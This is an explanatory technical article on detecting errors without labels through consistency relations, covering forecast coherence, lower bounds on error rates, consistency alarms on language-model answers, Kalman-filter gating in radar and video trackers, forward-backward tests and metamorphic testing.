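# Consistency checks over time and across queries as a way to find AI errors without labels

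## What a consistency check can prove

A consistency check finds errors by comparing a system's outputs with one another instead of with known correct answers. Engineers and researchers use such checks when correct answers are expensive to get, too hard for humans to work out, or dependent on future events. The outputs might be radar positions, objects a camera system detects in successive video frames, a language model's answers, or a forecaster's probabilities.

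Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of surviving its first round. A team that goes out in the first round cannot win, so the second number should be at least as large as the first. Anyone can see before the tournament starts that at least one number is wrong, but it is much harder to tell which. The forecaster may have overrated the team's chance of winning, underrated its chance of getting through the first round, or both.

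The ground truth of a query is its correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A label is a recorded correct answer that someone can use to mark an output. A consistency relation is a rule that when inputs are related in a particular way, their correct outputs must also be related in a particular way. A violation is a set of outputs that breaks the rule. The rule about winning and surviving is a hard relation. Correct answers always satisfy a hard relation, so a violation proves that at least one output is wrong. Correct answers usually satisfy a soft relation, but not always, so a violation is only evidence of an error. For example, a car that is visible in one frame of a video and again two frames later should normally be visible in between, but a passing lorry might have hidden it.

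The tournament example adapts one from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which used Argentina's chances at the 2026 World Cup. Nobody had labels for those forecasts in 2023, but we do now. Argentina survived the group stage and reached the final, where it lost 1–0 to Spain, according to the match report in PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026). These labels are weaker evidence of error than the inconsistency was. Events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time, so Argentina's defeat does not show that 50% was a bad forecast.

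### What "wrong" means for a probability

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, require a relation to hold both for the outcomes, written as 1 and 0, and for the probabilities that an accurate model of the world would give. The rule about winning and surviving meets both conditions, so at least one of the forecaster's two probabilities differs from the accurate one.

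A theorem from Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, makes the same point without any appeal to a "correct" probability. Score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and add the scores up, so that a lower total is better. Now compare the pair 50% and 40% with a rival forecaster who puts both chances at 45%:

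- If the team wins the title, the original pair scores 0.61 and the rival 0.605.
- If it survives the first round but does not win, as Argentina did, the scores are 0.61 and 0.505.
- If it goes out in the first round, they are 0.41 and 0.405.

Predd and colleagues proved that for any set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability, another set that obeys them scores better in every possible outcome. This holds for every continuous scoring rule under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

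A gambler can exploit the same flaw. The gambler sells the forecaster a 50-cent ticket that pays one dollar if the team wins, and buys from the forecaster a 40-cent ticket that pays one dollar if the team survives. This leaves the gambler 10 cents ahead. If the team wins, the two payouts cancel, and if it goes out at once, neither ticket pays. If it survives without winning, the gambler also collects a dollar.

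Paleka and colleagues use guaranteed profit of this kind, under a particular set of market rules, to measure how bad a violation is. They count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01. The pair 50% and 40% narrowly fails, with a profit of about 0.0102, while forecasts of 48% for winning and 47% for surviving would pass. The second pair still breaks the rule, so at least one of its numbers must be wrong. But the same forecaster might give 48% on one run and 50% on the next by chance alone, and an error that small is rarely worth flagging.

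### The general argument

Fluri and colleagues state the idea in a form that covers any kind of output. Take inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with ground truths $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Let $P$ be a condition on inputs and $Q$ a condition on outputs, both of which a person can verify. A consistency relation is the claim that

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

In the tournament case, $P$ is the condition that the first event cannot happen without the second, and $Q$ is the condition that the model gives the first event a probability no larger than the second's. If $f(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, a violation is a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for which $P$ holds but $Q$ fails on the outputs $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$.

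Outputs that violate $Q$ must include at least one error. If every output were correct, $f(x_i)$ would equal $y_i$ for every $i$, and $Q$ would hold over the outputs because it holds over the ground truths. This proof doesn't require knowing any of the $y_i$, which is why Fluri and colleagues could apply it to chess engines that play better than any human, as well as to forecasts and legal judgments. But it doesn't show which output is wrong or how many are, so if ten outputs conflict, we know only that at least one of the ten is wrong.

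The proof applies only under two conditions. The first is that $P$ holds. If rewording a question changes its meaning, the right answer may change too, and then a different answer is not a violation. Fluri and colleagues had a language model write some of their rewordings and checked them by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed a few unsound ones. They mostly used hard relations so that every violation would be a real bug, even though this meant finding fewer bugs. Looser relations would flag more possible bugs, but a person would have to check them.

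Proving an error through a consistency check also requires that a ground truth exists. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that logic alone cannot establish that one exists. His example is MT-Bench, a dataset in which human experts compare pairs of chatbot answers and agree on the better one about 80% of the time. If two AI judges disagree about such a pair, one of them may have made a mistake, or the pair may have no single right verdict.

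Checking an output against a label is a special case of checking consistency. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) write a label as a rule with no conditions, under which a given input must always produce a given output. If every rule is of this kind, the violation rate is the ordinary error rate. In this framework, a label is an unusually strong relation because it fixes one output completely, while other relations only restrict which combinations of outputs can occur.

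### Why a passed check proves so little

Correct outputs satisfy every hard relation, but outputs that satisfy them all may still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 1% chance of winning the World Cup and a 1% chance of surviving the group stage would have passed the check from the opening example but been badly wrong, because Argentina reached the final.

Li and colleagues studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradiction is symmetric: if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. BERT, a language model they trained on two standard datasets, broke this rule on 18.1% of all sentence pairs. For most pairs, though, it called neither ordering a contradiction, so it could not break the rule. Among the pairs where it called at least one ordering a contradiction, it broke the rule 59.6% of the time. A model that never answered "contradiction" would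 break the rule on 0% of all pairs, but it would be wrong about every contradiction in the data.

The extreme case is a system that returns the same output for every input. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, mention it as the limiting case of a method that trains two models separately and counts their disagreements. Two constant models never disagree, however bad they are. Checking more relations between answers can help. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the tournament check, and also passes a check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The same forecaster fails when asked for the chances of three different teams winning the same title, because the answers add up to 150%. But a forecaster who knows nothing about football and splits 100% evenly among all the teams passes that check too.

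A theorem by Predd and colleagues shows that among forecasts that obey the laws of probability, none beats another in every possible outcome. Choosing between them therefore takes information about the world, which comparing the forecasts with one another cannot provide. Corrada-Emmanuel makes a similar point about experts taking a test. If two experts disagree on an answer, they cannot both have full marks, but if they agree on every question, any score from zero to full marks is still possible.

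A consistent error is a wrong output that satisfies every relation being checked, such as the same wrong answer to every rewording of a question. Some designers of checks deliberately exclude these errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, for example, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out to detect only arbitrary false answers.

### A floor under the error rate

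Violations do more than expose individual mistakes. Counting them gives a lower limit on how often a system is wrong, still without labels.

Take $N$ questions and put each to a model in two wordings that share one correct answer. Suppose the two answers differ for $D$ of the questions. Two different answers cannot both equal the one correct answer, so each disagreement contains at least one error, and there are at least $D$ errors among the $2N$ answers. If $d = D/N$ is the disagreement rate and $e$ the average error rate over all the answers, then

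$$e \ge \frac{D}{2N} = \frac{d}{2}.$$

AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) gives the same inequality as a bound on disagreement. Two separately trained classifiers disagree at a rate between zero and twice their error rate.

If a model answers 1,000 questions twice each and gives different answers to 120 of them, at least 120 of its 2,000 answers are wrong, so its error rate is between 6% and 100%. The rate is 6% if one answer is right in every disagreement and both are right in every agreement, and 100% if every disagreement is between two different wrong answers and every agreement is on a wrong one. For yes-or-no questions, the maximum is 94%, because one of two opposite answers must be right, which leaves at most 1,880 wrong answers.

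Madani and colleagues squeeze out slightly more for yes-or-no tasks by adding an assumption. If the two answers come from models trained independently by the same method, then

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2} \le e \le \frac{1+\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

At a disagreement rate of 12%, this gives a range of 6.4% to 93.6%, so the extra assumption narrows the range by less than half a percentage point at either end. They remark that the upper limit is often useless, because people usually already know that a classifier is wrong less than half the time.

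Consistency checks can prove a minimum number of errors, and this minimum rises with more wordings of a question. If a model answers five versions of a question and the answers split three to two, at least two are wrong, since at best the larger group is right. Checks of relations other than "same answer" give a lower minimum. When each check involves three outputs, a violation guarantees only that at least one of the three is wrong, so the minimum error rate is a third of the violation rate. This calculation also assumes that no output appears in more than one check. If one wrong answer is compared with correct answers to ten rewordings, there are ten violations but only one error.

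The minimum error rate that a consistency check establishes applies only to the questions in the sample. Fluri and colleagues found that a search designed to provoke violations in a chess engine produced far more large violations than random sampling did. The violation rate from such a search can't be used to estimate how often the engine errs in ordinary play.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

In practice, people use consistency checks as alarms. A check flags some outputs as suspect, which someone then reviews or discards, and lets the rest through. Measuring how well a check finds errors requires labels, at least for a test set.

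Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, had them. They put financial questions with known answers to two language models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with altered versions: paraphrases, translations, reshuffled answer options and others. Each original answer got a consistency score between 0 and 1 according to how well the answers to its altered versions agreed with it and with each other. Treating every score below 0.8 as an alarm gives these counts:

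| | Answer wrong | Answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 801 | 1,577 | 2,378 |
| Unflagged | 1,213 | 19,579 | 20,792 |
| Total | 2,014 | 21,156 | 23,170 |

Of the 2,378 flagged outputs, 801 are wrong, so precision is 34%. The check flags 801 of the 2,014 wrong outputs, so recall is 40%.

The baseline for this 34% precision is the precision of flagging answers at random, which equals the overall error rate. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses the same baseline for its own failure detectors. The overall error rate here is 8.7%, so a flagged answer is about four times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. Discarding all the flagged answers would lower the error rate among the rest to 5.8%.

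A violation is meant to prove that at least one answer in the group is wrong, but the table counts only the original answer in each group. This is why two alarms in three can be false. If a model answers the original question correctly but gets the French translation wrong, the group contains an error, but the flagged answer is right. Any alteration that changed a question's meaning would also add false alarms.

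Precision and recall both depend on the alarm level. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the check flag at least as many answers, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision may fall. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector across all alarm levels. It is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong output as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With only the yes-or-no flag in the table as the score, the AUROC would be 0.66.

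Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, but AUROC does not. If the model were wrong 1% of the time instead of 8.7%, and the check kept the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on right answers, its AUROC would still be 0.66. Its precision would drop from 34% to about 5%, which means about 19 false alarms for every real error it flagged.

Anyone relying on a check needs to know how often its alarms are right and how many errors it misses. With a hard relation, we know in advance how often the alarms are right, at least for the group of outputs as a whole, but no relation can tell us how many errors the check misses. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 1,213 wrong answers, 60% of the total, raised no alarm. The researchers could count them only because they had an answer key for the questions the check had let through.

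## How radar and vision trackers reject implausible measurements

Radar engineers had to work without labels decades before language models existed. A radar following a boat also picks up echoes from waves, birds and other boats, and nothing in an echo shows where it came from. But a boat can't suddenly jump to a new place, so if the radar has followed it for a while, its next position should be close to where its course and speed would take it. An echo from far away probably came from something else. Tracking software expresses this closeness as a number, and much the same calculation now helps to follow people and cars through video.

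### One tracking cycle

The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps a running estimate of a target's state, such as its position and velocity, and corrects the estimate whenever a measurement comes in. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, sets out the standard check on each measurement. One cycle goes like this:

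1. Predict the state. If $\hat{x}$ is the latest estimate, the prediction is $\hat{x}^- = F\hat{x}$, where the matrix $F$ is the motion model. A common choice of $F$ moves the target along at constant velocity.
2. Work out how uncertain the prediction is. If $P$ is the covariance matrix of the old estimate (the variances of its errors and how they move together), the prediction has covariance $P^- = FPF^\top + Q$. The matrix $Q$ allows for unpredictable changes in the motion.
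3. Predict the measurement. The matrix $H$ converts a state into what the sensor should report, so the predicted measurement is $H\hat{x}^-$. If the sensor reports only position, $H$ drops the velocity.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual measurement $z$. The difference, $\nu = z - H\hat{x}^-$, is the innovation.
5. Compute the innovation's expected spread, $S = HP^-H^\top + R$. The first term comes from the uncertain prediction, and $R$ is the covariance of the sensor's own noise.
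6. Compute the normalised innovation squared, $\nu^\top S^{-1}\nu$, and accept the measurement only if this score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. The region around the prediction where measurements pass is the gate.

Suppose a boat's last estimated position was 100 metres east and 50 metres north of the radar, and it was moving 10 metres east and 5 metres north each second. One second later the predicted position is (110, 55). The radar reports (113, 61), so the innovation is (3, 6). If the prediction has a variance of 3 to the east and 8 to the north, and radar noise adds 1 to each, the variances in $S$ are 4 and 9. When the errors in the two directions are unrelated, the score is

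$$\frac{3^2}{4} + \frac{6^2}{9} = 2.25 + 4 = 6.25.$$

Dividing by the variances makes a miss count less in directions where the tracker's predictions are poor. The matrix form also accounts for correlation between errors. If the east and north errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would tend to have the same sign, so an innovation of (3, 6) would score only 4.33, while (3, −6) would score 12.33.

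Engineers choose the threshold using the chi-square distribution, which describes the sum of squares of independent standard normal variables. If the model is right and its errors are normal, the scores of true measurements follow this distribution, with one degree of freedom for each number in the measurement. In two dimensions, a true measurement's score exceeds $-2\ln\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$, so the threshold is 5.99 for a gate that accepts 95% of true measurements and 9.21 for one that accepts 99%. The boat's score of 6.25 fails the 95% gate but passes the 99% gate.

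A gate is therefore a soft relation: about 4.4% of true measurements would score 6.25 or more.

If the measurement passes, the filter moves its estimate towards it. Here the estimate moves three quarters of the way to the measurement in the east-west direction and eight ninths of the way in the north-south direction, ending at about (112.3, 60.3). The measurement gets more weight in the north-south direction because the prediction was less certain there.

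### What the threshold controls

The chi-square threshold fixes the share of true measurements that the gate rejects. Bailey, Upcroft and Durrant-Whyte (2006) point out in *Validation Gating for Non-Linear Non-Gaussian Target Tracking* that it doesn't fix the share of false measurements it rejects. That share depends on how many false echoes there are and where they fall, which the calculation leaves out.

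In two dimensions the gate is an ellipse of area $\pi\tau\sqrt{\det S}$, about 113 square metres for the boat's 95% gate and 174 for the 99% gate. If false echoes are spread evenly over the sea, the wider gate lets in 54% more of them, but it rejects only 1% of true measurements instead of 5%. Designers often accept the extra false echoes because the gate is only a first filter, and a more careful method can then choose among the measurements that remain. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the 9.21 threshold in a radar example where gating cuts the candidates for each track from dozens to a handful in dense traffic.

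The 95% is also an average over the target's possible positions. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a sensor that measures only a target's direction, or bearing, when the target is somewhere in a long, thin region. A gate that accepted the bearings most likely under the model ran from −10° to −0.36° and covered 95% of the predicted bearings. But a target near the close end of the region would have produced bearings of about −15° to −13°, and the gate would have rejected practically all of them. They propose a gate that instead accepts any bearing that points to a plausible target position.

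### Coasting, deletion and confirmation

When no measurement falls inside the gate, the tracker coasts, continuing with the prediction alone. Without corrections, $P$ grows, so $S$ and the gate grow too. If coasting doubled the boat's expected spread in both directions, the variances in $S$ would be 16 and 36, and the same innovation of (3, 6) would score 1.56 instead of 6.25.

A growing gate gives the tracker a chance to find its target again, but it also admits more false measurements. It can also make a badly lost track look like the best match for another target's measurement. Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017) noted in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* that when two tracks compete for one detection, the more uncertain track tends to get the better normalised score, because its distance is divided by a larger spread. Their tracker, DeepSORT, addresses this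 by matching recently seen tracks first.

Trackers eventually delete a track that repeatedly fails to match a new measurement. In its published tests, DeepSORT keeps an unmatched track for up to 30 frames. Its predecessor SORT, described by Bewley, Ge and colleagues in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016), kept one for only a single frame, partly because people don't walk at constant velocity, as its motion model assumes.

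Trackers apply a separate test to new tracks, because a single false echo could otherwise be recorded as a boat. DeepSORT treats a track as tentative for its first three frames and deletes it if any of those frames lacks a match. Orguner, in *Target Tracking*, gives a slightly more forgiving rule that requires hits in both of the first two radar scans and in at least two of the next three.

Counting hits gives a measurement at the edge of the gate as much weight as one in the middle. Orguner's lectures also describe a method that keeps a running score, the logarithm of the odds that the track follows a real target. A well-predicted measurement raises the score. A miss adds $\ln(1 - P_D P_G)$, which is negative, where $P_D$ is the chance that the sensor detects the target and $P_G$ is the chance that the gate accepts the detection. With $P_D = 0.9$ and $P_G = 0.99$, each miss lowers the score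 by about 2.2. If the designer will tolerate deleting 1% of real tracks and confirming 0.1% of false ones, the tracker deletes a track at −4.6 and confirms it at 6.9. A tentative track that starts at zero would be deleted on its third miss in a row.

### Weighing every measurement in the gate

Several echoes may fall inside the same gate. The simplest rule, nearest neighbour, uses the one with the lowest score and discards the rest. If that echo is false, the filter still updates as if it certainly came from the target. The update moves the estimate the wrong way and shrinks $P$, so the next gate may be both misplaced and too small.

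Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, avoided this hard choice by using all the measurements in the gate. Their method gives measurement $i$ the probability $\beta_i$ of being the true one, and gives $\beta_0$ to the possibility that none of them is:

$$\beta_i = \frac{f_i}{b + \sum_j f_j}, \qquad \beta_0 = \frac{b}{b + \sum_j f_j}, \qquad b = \frac{m}{V}\cdot\frac{1 - P_D P_G}{P_D P_G}.$$

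Here $f_i$ is the probability density of measurement $i$ if it came from the target, $m$ is the number of measurements in the gate, and $V$ is the gate's area. $b$ is larger when the gate is crowded or the sensor is unreliable.

Suppose the boat's 99% gate contains a second echo, with an innovation of (−2, 0) and a score of 1, and the radar detects the boat 90% of the time. The probability that the second echo came from the boat is 86.3%, compared with 6.2% for the original echo, at (3, 6), and 7.5% for neither. Nearest neighbour would correct the estimate with (−2, 0), while probabilistic data association uses the weighted average, (−1.54, 0.37). The latter method also adds to $P$ according to how far apart the candidates are, so conflicting measurements increase the tracker's uncertainty and widen its next gate.

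Bar-Shalom and Tse compared the two methods in simulations, with 50 runs at each level of clutter. With an average of 2.25 false returns in a standard gate, nearest neighbour lost the target in about 40% of runs. Their method tracked reliably with an average of two false returns. It needed about 1.4 times as much computation as nearest neighbour with two returns in the gate, and 1.8 times as much with four. The method applied only to targets that don't manoeuvre.

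### Gates in video

Most video trackers start with a detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person or car in a frame. The tracker then has to link the boxes that show the same person or car in successive frames.

SORT uses a Kalman filter to predict where each box will be, then compares predicted and detected boxes by their overlap. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and SORT rejects pairs whose overlap is too small. If two boxes are 100 pixels wide and differ only in horizontal position, an offset of 50 pixels gives an overlap of 0.33, and an offset of 70 pixels gives 0.18. A minimum of 0.2 would rule out a match at 70 pixels but not at 50.

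An overlap gate is easy to use because it needs no estimate of $S$. But it doesn't widen when the prediction is uncertain, and an error of a few pixels reduces the overlap much more for a small, distant person than for a large, near one. In *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a distance based on $S$ gave better tracking than the overlap of three-dimensional boxes.

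DeepSORT went back to the chi-square gate, testing four numbers together (the two coordinates of the box's centre, its height and its aspect ratio) against a 95% threshold of 9.4877. The gate is less reliable when the camera moves, because this shifts everything in the picture at once and produces large innovations even when nobody has moved. Wojke and colleagues therefore matched people by appearance and used the gate only to rule out impossible matches. On a standard pedestrian benchmark, this reduced the number of times the tracker switched a person's identity from 1,423 to 781. False detections rose from 8,698 to 12,852, mostly because the detector sometimes responded to fixed parts of the scene. The tracker joined these repeated errors into stable, stationary tracks, which can look just like people standing still.

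*ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used agreement over time to recover detections as well as to reject them. A detector gives every box a confidence score, and most earlier trackers threw away boxes with low scores. But a person walking behind a pillar often gets a low score. ByteTrack first matches high-confidence boxes to existing tracks, then tries to match the remaining tracks to low-confidence boxes, and discards the low-confidence boxes that match nothing. Compared with SORT, this raised a standard accuracy measure, which penalizes missed people, false detections and identity switches, from 74.6 to 76.6. Identity switches fell from 291 to 159. But on a driving dataset with large camera movements and a low frame rate, Kalman predictions failed and the researchers left them out.

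Current trackers still use these ideas, although the gate is rarely the part that matters most. In *Beyond the Survey* (2026), which compares trackers on six datasets, better detectors improved performance by more than 10%, compared with less than 5% for better ways of linking the boxes. Some newer systems use a single network to detect objects and link them, which handles uneven detections better but needs far more computing power. Others keep the gate and improve $S$. The multi-camera tracker in *CalibTrack* (2026) uses the same 99% threshold of 9.21 but learns its covariances. In its tests, trying 16 combinations of gate settings changed a measure of how well trackers preserve identities by up to 5.34 points, with the largest changes occurring under a pooled covariance estimate rather than the learned one.

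### Tracking forward and back

Some trackers follow a single point, such as the corner of a window, instead of a whole object. Kalal, Mikolajczyk and Matas (2010), in *Forward-Backward Error*, tested such trackers by running them in both directions. The tracker follows the point from the first frame to the last, then starts from where it ended and tracks back to the first frame. The forward-backward error is the distance between the original point and the place where the backward track ends. If something hides the point halfway through, the tracker will usually start following something else, and the backward track will probably end in the wrong place.

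To test this, they distorted 100 photographs in known ways, so they knew where every point should go. The tracker put 65% of points within two pixels of the right place. Accepting only points with a forward-backward error below one pixel kept 95% of the correctly tracked points, and 96% of the points it kept were correct. These figures imply that the test flagged about 93% of the wrong points and that about 91% of its flags were right. The check that Zhang, Gondara and Novikova applied to language models flagged 40% of the errors, and 34% of its flags were right. But artificially distorted photographs are an easy setting, and over a third of the tracked points were wrong, which makes high precision easier to reach.

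Kalal and colleagues note that the forward-backward test can't be applied to a tracker that uses reversibility to make its predictions, because such a tracker's forward and backward paths agree by construction. A tracker that never moved its point would also have a forward-backward error of zero, even if the target moved.

That warning matters more now that developers train trackers on round trips. *STEP* (2026) trains a tracker for surgical video and penalizes it if it fails to return to its starting point. A tracker trained only this way could learn to return reliably without following the right piece of tissue, so *STEP* also uses physical measurements of where the tissue ended up, with five measured clips for every round-trip clip.

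Researchers also use the test to clean training data not labelled by hand. *You Are Your Best Teacher* (2025) describes a system that discards surgical tracks with a large round-trip error and trains on the rest. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) kept a video frame only if more than 85% of its pixels passed a forward-backward check, and further filters left 195 million frames. The benefit can be small. In *DynEoMT* (2026), which distinguishes moving objects from still ones, the check raised the balanced accuracy of automatic labels from 75.5% to 76.0% but cut the share of objects with a label from 99.2% to 97.1%.

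*Investigating the trackability of landmarks in NBI and WLI* (Below, Gerli and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent point trackers and an older box tracker on 61 videos of the larynx. For the vocal folds under white light, the average distance between the forward and backward paths was about 7 or 8 pixels for the recent trackers and 226 for the older one. A distance of 226 pixels clearly shows that tracking failed. The paper is more cautious about small distances, which show that the two paths agree but not that the tracker followed the right anatomy.

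In *Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling*, Aydemir, Güney and Xie (2026) replaced the fixed rule with a learned one. They run six trackers on the same point, and a network trained on synthetic videos with known positions chooses the most reliable answer in each frame. In a test on robot videos with five of the trackers, the network's choices placed 83.1% of points accurately, averaged over several distance limits, compared with 78.0% for random choices. The method works because the trackers tend to fail at different moments.

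### How gates fail

A gate compares each measurement with a prediction, so it can reject a correct measurement when the target moves in a way the motion model didn't predict. For example, a tracker might predict that a car will continue at constant speed, with a variance of 4 square metres along the road. If the driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car is 4 metres behind its predicted position after one second. The score is 16/4 = 4, just above the 95% threshold for one dimension, 3.84, so the tracker rejects the measurement and coasts. A second later the car is 16 metres behind, and even if the standard deviation has doubled to 4 metres, the score is 16. The first wrong rejection has made the next more likely, and the rejected measurements may start a second track for the same car.

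A larger $Q$ would widen the gate enough for hard braking, but it would also let in more clutter all the time. A drone tracker in *Image-Domain Tilt Constrained Distributed Fusion for Maneuvering UAV Tracking* (2026) uses two thresholds instead. It accepts measurements below the lower threshold as normal and rejects those above the higher one. It also uses measurements between the two, but assumes they are noisier, so they move the estimate less.

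A gate also works well only if $S$ is accurate. In two dimensions, if $S$ is $c$ times its correct size, a 95% gate rejects a fraction $0.05^c$ of true measurements. Halving $S$ from its correct size raises the rejection rate from 5% to 22%. Doubling it lowers the rate to 0.25%, but the gate then covers twice the area and admits twice as much evenly spread clutter. Even when $S$ is correct, an error that grows slowly enough may never fall outside the gate.

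*ARC-SORT* (2026) suggests how wrong $S$ can be in practice. Adding a 95% gate on four measurements to a video tracker cut its tracking score from 77.04 to 71.26. Loosening the gate recovered most of the loss, but the score was still only 76.53 with a threshold of 100. If $S$ had been right and the errors normal, a true detection would exceed that threshold about once in $10^{20}$ tries, so the gate should not have affected true matches. Either the tracker's $S$ was often much too small, or its targets often moved in ways to which its model gave almost no probability.

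### Why accepted measurements look too good

Engineers can test whether $S$ is right by averaging the scores. When the model is correct, the average over all true measurements equals the number of dimensions, so it should be 2 in two dimensions. A higher average suggests that $S$ is too small, and a lower one that $S$ is too large. But a working tracker usually records scores only for the measurements it accepted, so the average leaves out the highest scores, which the gate removed.

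Or worked out the size of this effect for a filter whose model is exactly right. In two dimensions, with a gate that accepts a share $P_G$ of true measurements, the average accepted score as a fraction of its nominal value is

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{(1-P_G)\ln(1-P_G)}{P_G}.$$

This is 84.2% for a 95% gate and 95.3% for a 99% gate. The average score falls to 1.685 or 1.907, respectively, even though nothing is wrong with the filter. Choosing the nearest of several measurements lowers the average much further. If two candidates pass a 95% gate and both follow the distribution of true measurements, the lower of their scores averages 0.91. With five, the lowest averages 0.38.

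This matters when software adjusts the noise level automatically. An average accepted score of 1.685 makes $R$ look too large, so the software reduces it. This shrinks $S$ and tightens the gate, so the tracker rejects more true measurements. The process eventually stops. If the software could rescale all of $S$ to bring the average accepted score back to 2, $S$ would settle at about 72% of its correct size, and a nominal 95% gate would then reject about 12% of true measurements.

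Or's simulation of the more realistic case, in which the software adjusts only $R$, used 1,200 runs of 120 steps. The estimated noise level settled at 0.797 times the true one, and the tracker missed 9.0% of its updates, compared with 6.4% when $R$ stayed at its correct value. Dividing each accepted score by $\gamma$ before comparing the average with 2 raised the estimate to 1.042 times the true level and reduced missed updates to 6.1%. The average position error also fell, from 4.89 to 4.14, although the confidence intervals overlap.

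The most accurate filter in the simulation had no gate, and its average position error was 3.28. The simulation contained no false measurements, so a gate could only reject good ones.

### From trackers to AI outputs

Most parts of a tracker have a rough counterpart in checks on the outputs of AI systems:

| In a tracker | In a check on AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Motion model | A consistency relation, such as "a reworded question has the same answer" |
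| Predicted measurement | The output that the system's other outputs imply |
| Innovation | The difference between the actual output and the implied one |
| Expected spread, $S$ | How much correct outputs normally differ from one another |
| Normalised innovation squared | A consistency score |
| Gate | The alarm level, which separates flagged from unflagged outputs |
| Coasting after a rejection | Keeping an earlier output, or withholding the new one |
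| Confirming a track after several hits | Accepting an answer only if it recurs over several runs |
| Probabilistic data association | Weighting several answers instead of picking one |
| Forward-backward test | Asking for the capital of France, then asking which country has that capital |
| Average score of accepted measurements | Agreement among the answers that passed, which overstates the model's consistency |

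The analogy is weakest where the tracker relies on a motion model and a known noise level, because a language model usually has neither. Engineers can measure a radar's noise in advance, compute $S$, and choose what share of true measurements to reject before they have any labels. No similar formula predicts how much a language model's correct answers will vary when someone rewords the question. In Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's data, an alarm level of 0.8 flagged 7.5% of the right answers, but measuring that rate required an answer key. Video tracking falls between the two, because objects move fairly smoothly but the size of a detector's errors changes from scene to scene.

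A tracker's prediction combines many earlier measurements, so when a new measurement conflicts with it, engineers have some reason to suspect the new measurement. When a language model gives two conflicting answers, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong. A satellite-navigation receiver with enough spare signals can identify a faulty one. Asking a language model the question a third way may help similarly, but only if the model doesn't repeat its mistake.

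## Choosing relations that correct answers must satisfy

The consistency relation for a radar tracker comes from physics, because a boat can't move instantly from one place to another. Anyone checking a route planner, a chess engine or a language model has to find other kinds of relations. Software testers have been finding such relations since the 1990s, and many checks on AI systems follow their method.

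### Metamorphic testing

Testers normally compare a program's output with the correct one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a method for cases where nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program once, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. Testers call the rule connecting the outputs a metamorphic relation, which is another name for a consistency relation.

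Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether a route is the shortest, but the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A. If the shortest route goes through B, the shortest distances from A to B and from B to C must add up to the total. In their example, a faulty program returned a distance of 34 for one trip, and reversing the trip and splitting it in two exposed the fault.

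This kind of check can expose a bug even when the first answer is right. Another of their programs solves sets of linear equations but has a bug in the step that chooses which equation to use next. For one set of three equations, it still returned the correct solution, so a tester who put that solution back into the equations would have found nothing wrong. Swapping two of the equations shouldn't affect the solution, but it made the program fail.

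*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In 70, researchers test language models or systems built on them for problems such as invented facts, social bias and faulty code. In 34, researchers use language models to help with the testing, for example by proposing relations or rewriting inputs. Some studies do both. Testers can also compare outputs other than text. For an agent that books flights, they can compare the bookings themselves, since two runs may describe the same booking in different words.

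### Types of relation

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. The most common kind requires two outputs to be the same. The first three rows of this table are examples of that kind, and the other rows show other kinds.

| Type | Example | Error it can expose | Hard or soft? |
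|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "What is the capital of Chile?" and "Which city is Chile's capital?" have the same answer | Reliance on particular words | Hard if the meaning is identical |
| Reordering | Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change which one is right | A preference for the first option | Hard, unless an option refers to another's position |
| Translation | A question has the same answer in English and French | A fact the model can recall in only one language | Soft in practice, because translation can shift the meaning |
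| Negation | The chances that women will and won't hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 add up to 100% | A tendency to agree with any statement | Hard |
| Implication | If one sentence implies a second, and the second contradicts a third, the first contradicts the third | Judging sentences by the words they share | Hard |
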